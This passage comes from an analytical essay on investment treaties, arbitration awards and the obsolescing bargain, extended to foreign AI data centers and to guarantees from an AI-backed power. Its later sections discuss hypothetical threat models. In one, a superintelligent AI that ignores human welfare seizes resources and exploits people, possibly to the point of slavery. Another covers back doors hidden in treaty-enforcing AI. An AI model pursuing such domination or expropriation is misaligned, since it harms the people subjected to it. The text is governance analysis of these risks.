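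Treaties may still restrain governments by making a broken promise public. Bauerle Danzman cites research by Allee and Peinhardt, who found that foreign investment falls substantially after an investor sues a state at ICSID. If that is right, a government loses foreign investment even when it wins the case. But investors tend to sue during a crisis or a change of policy, which would deter new investment even without a lawsuit.

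### What investors won, and what they collected

By UNCTAD's count, states had won about 37 percent of the treaty cases concluded by the end of 2020 and investors somewhat under 30 percent. The two sides had settled about a fifth, and investors had dropped most of the rest. States won many cases because the tribunal found it had no jurisdiction. When tribunals ruled on whether the state had broken the treaty, investors won more often than they lost.

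In cases that investors had won by the end of 2017, tribunals awarded on average about 40 percent of the sum claimed. The average award was around $500 million, but the median was about $20 million. The award to the Yukos shareholders made up well over half of the total amount awarded.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a treaty deters a government from breaking its promise. In the mine example, the state gains 1,100 by raising its tax to the limit. Suppose the company has an even chance of winning, the tribunal awards 40 percent of the loss, and the state pays four awards out of five. The state can then expect to pay back 176 of the 1,100. Companies often claim more than they have lost, so 40 percent of a claim may be close to the whole loss. If so, the expected repayment rises to 440, and the state still keeps 660.

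An expected repayment of 16 to 40 percent has about the same effect as outside enforcement that works 16 to 40 percent of the time. In Thomas and Worrall's model, a patient state that faces no outside enforcement needs to collect 0.40 a year in tax on an investment of 1, or it will seize the investment. Enforcement that works 16 percent of the time lowers the necessary tax to 0.35, and enforcement that works 40 percent of the time lowers it to 0.26. Treaties should therefore make investment somewhat more attractive, which is roughly what the better statistical studies suggest. A flagrant seizure would probably lead to an award more than half the time, so treaties probably deter open seizures more than this example implies.

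Small companies benefit less from treaty arbitration. Brada and colleagues note that a case can cost an investor more than $5 million. An investor that expects to collect 16 percent of its claim would have to claim more than $31 million to cover that cost, unless the state has to pay the investor's legal fees.

Most states eventually pay arbitration awards or settle for a somewhat smaller sum, according to a 2020 review of states' records by the lawyers Emmanuel Gaillard and Ilija Mitrev Penushliski. Even governments that had denounced arbitration have paid. Ecuador cancelled Occidental's oil contract in 2006 and left ICSID three years later, but it paid the company about $980 million in 2016. Bolivia paid $357 million in 2014 for its seizure of a gas company partly owned by BP.

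The record is much worse by value, because Russia and Venezuela owe some of the largest sums. Spain has also resisted paying. By 2025 it had lost more than 20 cases over its cuts to payments for renewable energy and owed roughly €1.5 billion. The European Commission argues that compensation for a lost subsidy is itself an illegal subsidy, and in March 2025 it forbade Spain to pay one of the awards. Spain has strong courts and pays its bondholders, so default on awards is not limited to isolated or bankrupt states.

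### Did treaties end the obsolescing bargain?

Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells, in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* (2021), argued that treaties and arbitration clauses had made Vernon's idea out of date. A government that had signed a poor contract could once correct it when its bargaining position improved. Now the company can refuse and claim its lost profits before a tribunal. Sauvant and Wells concluded that governments have to get their contracts right at the start.

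A treaty that protects a contract's original terms does so just as firmly when those terms are bad for the state. Suppose an inexperienced government agrees to a tax of 40 a year on the mine when it could have had 80. After three years it learns what other countries charge and raises the tax to 80. Without a treaty, the company would probably complain and pay, because it would still make a profit over the life of the mine. With the treaty, the company can claim back the extra 40 a year for the remaining seven years, or 280 in total.

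Pakistan's experience shows how expensive this can become. A company owned by Barrick and Chile's Antofagasta had spent about $220 million exploring the Reko Diq copper and gold deposit when the province of Balochistan refused it a mining lease in 2011. Two years later, Pakistan's Supreme Court declared the original 1993 agreement void. In 2019 an ICSID tribunal nevertheless awarded the company about $5.8 billion, including interest, although the mine had never been built. The award was nearly as large as the $6 billion loan that the International Monetary Fund had approved for Pakistan that same month. In 2022 Pakistan settled the dispute by agreeing to let Barrick develop the deposit with a half share.

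Reko Diq supports Sauvant and Wells's argument, but Bolivia's gas contracts do not. Mali, too, obtained more money and a larger share from Barrick in 2025 while the company had a case pending at ICSID. Companies still accept new terms when they want to keep a profitable mine and the host state can stop them from running it. The state now must weigh the risk of an arbitration award before making a demand, but its bargaining power still grows once the company has invested.

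Investors probably don't consider the problem solved, either. If treaties had ended the obsolescing bargain, the countries that signed them should have attracted far more investment than Brada and colleagues found. Both findings would make sense if companies often ignore treaties when they decide to invest and discover them when a dispute begins. In that case, some host states have taken on treaty obligations and received little in return. Sauvant and Wells's advice holds either way, because a government can't know in advance whether a company will renegotiate or sue.

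### Leaving the treaties

A treaty protects a long-term investment only if a later government cannot cancel the treaty on its own. Between 1995 and 2021, governments cancelled 176 bilateral treaties without the other side's agreement. India accounted for 75 of these, Ecuador for 25 and Indonesia for 21.

Bolivia was the first country to leave ICSID, in 2007. Ecuador adopted a constitution in 2008 that restricts treaties with international arbitration, left ICSID soon afterwards and cancelled its last investment treaties in 2017. A later government, which wanted more foreign investment, rejoined ICSID in 2021, but voters refused in a 2024 referendum to lift the constitutional restriction. India turned against its treaties after an Australian mining company won a case in 2011 over long delays in Indian courts. Its current model treaty generally requires investors to pursue local remedies for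 at least five years before going to arbitration.

Leaving ICSID does not end a state's investment treaties, and many of those treaties let investors use other tribunals. Cancelling a treaty has a delayed effect because its survival clause (or sunset clause) usually protects existing investments for another ten to twenty years. At first, only new investments go unprotected, so any drop in investment after India's cancellations has to come from new projects.

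Survival clauses keep protecting existing investments after a treaty ends. *Strategized Exit* (Wu 2024), a study of 473 treaties, notes that these clauses were meant to lock host states into their promises. It argues that a long survival period can also suit a host state whose reputation has improved. Such a state can leave the treaty without alarming the companies already there, and may no longer need it to attract new ones.

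The Energy Charter Treaty protects energy investments across much of Europe and Asia, and its survival clause continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Italy left at the start of 2016. The following year a British oil company, Rockhopper, sued Italy for refusing permission to develop an oil field off the Adriatic coast, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it €190 million. A committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the survival clause. France, Germany and Poland left the treaty in 2023, partly because they feared it would make phasing out fossil fuels expensive. Britain and the European Union followed in 2025. A power company that invested in France before its withdrawal could in principle sue until December 2043.

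Survival clauses are much weaker when both governments want to remove them. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that an arbitration between a Dutch insurer and Slovakia was incompatible with EU law. Two years later, 23 member states agreed to cancel the investment treaties among themselves and the treaties' survival clauses. In 2024 EU members also declared that the Energy Charter's survival clause did not apply between them. Some tribunals still hear claims between EU countries, but investors now have to collect their awards against the wishes of their own governments.

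Only states are parties to an investment treaty, so the companies it protects have no vote on changing or ending it. A host state acting alone usually remains bound for a decade or more, but it can sometimes end its obligations at once if the home state agrees. Investment treaties freed companies from having to ask their home state to take up each claim, but a company with a 30-year project still depends on that state not to agree to remove the protection.

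## Applying the model to AI: data centers abroad and guarantees from an AI-backed power

A data center that trains or runs artificial intelligence is a sunk investment, much like a mine. It needs land, permits, cooling and a large supply of electricity, and its owner cannot move any of these to another country. American companies already run such centers abroad, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump announced agreements to build some of the most advanced ones in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

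Brookings, an American think tank, raises the concern in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) that host states may gain leverage over the United States. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, a host state could exploit that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and moving the centers would be too expensive to be a quick solution. Brookings expects the risk to vary with the host state, the operator and the work the center does, and it does not conclude that companies should build only at home.

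Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, an advertisement from a law firm that represents investors, comes close to restating Vernon's thesis for data centers. But several of the firm's examples concern new projects. Ireland stopped new grid connections for data centers around Dublin in 2021, Singapore stopped new construction in 2019, and Illinois suspended its tax incentives for new centers from July 2026. None of these governments worsened the terms of an existing center. The firm's better precedents come from solar power, where Spain cut payments to existing plants and Italy cut tariffs by 17 to 25 percent after guaranteeing them for 20 years.

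A host state would have room to do the same to a data center. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt center in the United States and puts its lifetime value at roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner $441 million, about 4 percent of that value. A government that controls the power supply could therefore charge far more than it had promised without making the owner want to close.

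### How a data center differs from a mine

Chips and servers make up about 80 percent of the capital cost of a data center, according to research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and owners replace them every three to six years. A host state that wants the center to stay up to date therefore needs the company to keep investing.

Suppose a company spends 200 on a data center's building and power supply, and 800 on chips that last five years. The data center earns 300 a year after running costs. Over ten years it earns 3,000, of which 1,000 covers the initial investment and 800 a second set of chips, leaving 1,200 for the company and the host state to divide. They agree on a tax of 60 a year, or 600 in total. If the state instead takes the whole 300 a year from the start, the company won't buy the second set of chips, and the state collects 1,500 over five years, 900 more than the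 agreed tax would have raised. If the first chips had lasted ten years, the state would have gained 2,400 by breaking its promise.

A host state is less tempted to seize chips than longer-lived equipment, but the temptation remains, and it is greatest just after new chips arrive. A company can reduce it by installing the chips in stages, as some chemical companies did with their plants.

The example also assumes that the center earns as much after the state turns on its owner as it did before, which is unlikely if the state seizes the center outright. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the host state does not automatically control the AI models in a foreign-owned center, that the hardware comes from foreign suppliers, and that any local copy of a model falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. The state could run other software on the seized chips but might struggle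 to replace them. In this respect, a data center is more like the factory that makes gearboxes for one company's cars, which is worth little to anyone who seizes it.

A host state may therefore get more from threatening to switch a data center off than from taking it over. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage to OPEC members' power over oil. They think a country with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing capacity could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that capacity offline. Such a threat would put pressure on the home state as well as the company. But the home state could respond by withholding chips and, in the Gulf, military protection. Most mining companies had much less to threaten a host state with once they had built their mines.

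Investment treaties are a poor fit for assets that age as quickly as AI chips, because arbitration can take years. Philip Morris's case against Uruguay took six years, long enough for a data center's owner to replace all of its chips.

A host state's good faith also cannot remove the physical danger to data centers. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of insuring $100 million of Gulf property against war then rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million.

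### A promise from a power that rests on AI

A harder case is an AI-backed power, meaning a government that relies on AI for most of its production and defence. Such a government might let a community leave and settle elsewhere, and promise to respect what the community builds there. The settlers would then resemble foreign investors, because they would put their effort into farms, power stations and homes that they cannot move, and would depend on a much stronger party to keep its promise. This comparison is an inference from the history of foreign investment, not a finding of any study of AI.

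Investors could sometimes call on their home state's navy for protection. The community has no home state to call on because it has just left its only one. Another power might defend it, but would have to be strong enough to face AI-run forces and might demand something in return, as the United States did when it helped Anglo-Iranian. If the AI-backed power has no equal, nobody can offer this protection.

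Many host states kept their promises because they wanted future investment, such as another mine or loan. An economy in which AI does most of the work may need neither capital nor labour from outside. The power would then gain little from future trade with the community, and the agreement would no longer be self-enforcing, however patient the power was.

Such a rich power might also have little to gain from seizing a few farms. Its lack of interest, rather than its promise, would protect the community for a time. That protection could end as soon as someone found valuable minerals under the fields or the power wanted the land for solar panels.

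Foreign courts can press a state to compensate investors by seizing assets it needs abroad. PDVSA paid ConocoPhillips while it needed its Caribbean terminals, but the Russian state has paid the Yukos shareholders almost nothing. An AI-backed power that made nearly everything at home would be more like Russia. The threat of losing data centers abroad could still make it pay, provided it needed them and the host country was willing to enforce a seizure order.

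**Skills the ruler cannot replace.** Chile spent years learning the copper business and was still short of experienced managers when it took the mines in 1971. An AI-backed power could probably do without the community's engineers from the start. It might also need fewer people of its own. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that AI could make authoritarian rulers less dependent on skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and on armies, which may become rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that even a dictator needs supporters, who can desert, and that an automated army and bureaucracy could end this dependence too. Host states whose rulers faced stronger constraints seized oil companies less often, and those constraints work partly because officials and soldiers can refuse an order.

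Outside force and foreign courts would keep some of their effect as long as other powers of similar strength existed. The AI-backed power would need others' investment and skills only during a transition, while it still had to buy chips, energy or expertise from them. If it became self-sufficient and had no rivals, none of the four supports would remain.

Like a host state dealing with a mining company, the AI-backed power would have the most reason to keep its promise when making it, and less once the community had built something worth taking. But in Vernon's thesis the host state gains bargaining power largely because of the investment itself, whereas the AI-backed power would grow stronger whatever the community did.

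### Binding the power before it grows

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a similar problem between large states. They suppose that AI might let the United States overwhelm its rivals, and that the rivals might start a war to prevent this. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would leave them alone even if it became able to destroy them.

The main obstacle to such guarantees is the "power shift problem". A penalty that restrains a state today must still restrain it after AI has made it far stronger. Suppose a country with a yearly income of 1,000 deposits 100 abroad and agrees to lose it if it breaks its promise. If AI then makes its economy 50 times larger, the deposit falls from 10 percent of a year's income to 0.2 percent. The country's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and dominance may look more attractive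 once it is within reach.

For these reasons, Patell and Guest expect the usual ways of showing good faith to do little. A public promise works if someone will punish the leader who breaks it, but voters may not object to a broken promise that benefits their own country, and other states may be too weak to retaliate. Spending money up front to show sincerity doesn't help either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful one and would pay just as readily.

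A deposit is more promising if the country making it can leave it abroad indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips. The United States could keep many of them in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The dependence on host states that concerns Brookings would then serve as a guarantee.

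Patell and Guest acknowledge that a deposit small enough to be politically acceptable might be too small to deter an attack. The United States might also retake the chips by force, although it would have to strike the victim and the host at the same time. Chips also age, so the deposit loses most of its value within a few years unless the United States keeps sending new ones. A government that planned to break its promise could stop sending them, but the missing deliveries would give some warning.

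Their more ambitious proposals would remove the option of breaking the promise:

- AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or that refuse to help attack another country even if their operator tells them to
- weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that stop working outside a set area
- automatic locks that disable military data centers or other key assets if their owner strikes first

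The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked somewhat like an automatic lock. If one party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

If they worked, these devices would do more than a stabilization clause, which could make a seizure more expensive but could not prevent it. But it is much less clear that they would work. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would have to be sure that no secret system existed, which might require tracking computing power across the whole United States. A restricted AI system could also help build an unrestricted successor, or make a discovery that led to an ordinary weapon.

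Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very difficult to make a credible promise if its rivals were certain it was about to become dominant. They think it more likely that rivals would be unsure, and they are more hopeful about that case because partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

The departing community would have less bargaining power than these rivals. The United States has a reason to bind itself because other large states could attack it first, but a small community cannot make that threat. The community would have to obtain the deposit or the inspections before it left, while the power still wanted something from it, or find a stronger ally that wanted the same guarantees.

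MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic that AI could make promises binding. Two countries could build the terms of a treaty into their automated armies in a way that each could check. They could also have a separate AI system, a "treaty bot", enforce the treaty. A country might also bind itself alone, for example by committing to retaliate after an attack even if retaliation would hurt it too.

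However, someone has to build and inspect the system. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, points out that one side could hide a back door in a treaty bot, and that a less sophisticated side might be unable to find it. This objection is especially serious for the community, which would be relying on a system that its former rulers understood much better.

MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves list such commitments among the dangers of AI, because an agreement could persist after both sides had come to regret it. Governments can agree to end an investment treaty along with its survival clause, but a treaty bot might not let them. An expiry date or a procedure for amendment would reduce the danger of locking in bad terms, though the stronger side could then press for new ones.

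### Would a far stronger AI hold back anyway?

The economist Henry Thompson doubts that a binding promise is necessary. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson imagines an AI system that is far more capable than people, gives no weight to their welfare, and wants something they produce, such as zinc. Thompson argues that self-interest would often stop the system from taking everything.

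If people can flee to the territory of a rival AI, taking everything today leaves less to take tomorrow. Even if they have nowhere to go, people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. In both cases the AI settles for a moderate share if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, and s is what it gets in each later year. T is what it gets every year if it takes only a moderate share, and δ is its patience. If S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6, the AI takes only the moderate share as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI system to be patient, since it can copy itself and has no natural lifespan.

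An AI that will deal with people only once has no future income to protect. Thompson's answer, taken from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa, is that people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it has to pay in advance. It will pay if zinc delivered later is worth more to it than leaving people alone. If trading is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3, its discount factor for the wait has to be at least 0.6 for it to trade.

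These arguments all depend on people being worth more to the AI as producers than the land and energy they use. Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superior AI would still want human labour. Even if the AI is better at mining, it may gain more by leaving mining to people and working on harder problems. But the AI could also take the mine and the electricity and use them more productively. If it could earn 8 a year after the seizure instead of 2, the condition would require a δ of 2, which is impossible because δ cannot exceed 1. Patience would therefore not stop the AI from seizing them, just as it does not stop a state that can run a mine alone.

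Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might not need anything from people, and suggests that it would then have little reason to steal from them. It could still harm people as a side effect of its own projects, and Thompson proposes that they might pay it to stop. But they would probably have little to offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

Even if Thompson is right, the community would be much worse off than if the AI kept its promise. The AI would take as much as it could without discouraging production, and Thompson acknowledges that this could amount to slavery. Rival powers would also protect the community less than they do in the model, where people who flee can take part of their productive capacity with them. A community that has put its effort into buildings and farmland would have to leave most of it behind.

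Assadi gives a reason for restraint that does not depend on what people produce. Anyone who takes part in an expropriation has to worry about being next. Property in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. Assadi thinks they don't seize the property mainly because nobody else's would then be safe, and people would stop working and investing. Assadi therefore proposes giving AI systems property of their own, so that they too would have something to lose.

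In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi cites the roughly 80 percent fall in Russian industrial output after the Bolsheviks nationalized industry. Russia was also in a civil war, so expropriation can't account for the whole fall.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that the AI systems could draw a line between those who produce something and those who don't, and then expropriate people without threatening each other. Assadi replied that today's productive systems will eventually become obsolete, so they would not want such a rule. This reply is reasonable as long as AI keeps improving and older systems cannot upgrade.

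The history of foreign investment gives Filan's objection more support. Chile's conservatives voted to nationalize the copper mines after making sure that the amendment could not apply to farms or factories. Many governments in the 1960s and 1970s expropriated foreign companies but left most other private property alone. People can evidently support an expropriation when they trust that it will not extend to their own property.

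Assadi's own example of the Cherokee supports the same conclusion. The United States had made treaties with them, but under President Andrew Jackson it took their land and moved them west. Assadi argues that this was a mistake because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and later wars worse. But these consequences did not prevent the seizure, and the settlers kept the land. Assadi also accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property can be rational.

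The argument fails completely if one AI system can meet all its own needs, as Assadi concedes in the AXRP interview, because such a system has no trading partners to scare off. It would also fail for a ruler who personally controlled all of a country's AI systems. A community would have more reason to trust a power whose AI systems belonged to many separate owners who feared for their own property and could refuse to take part in a seizure.
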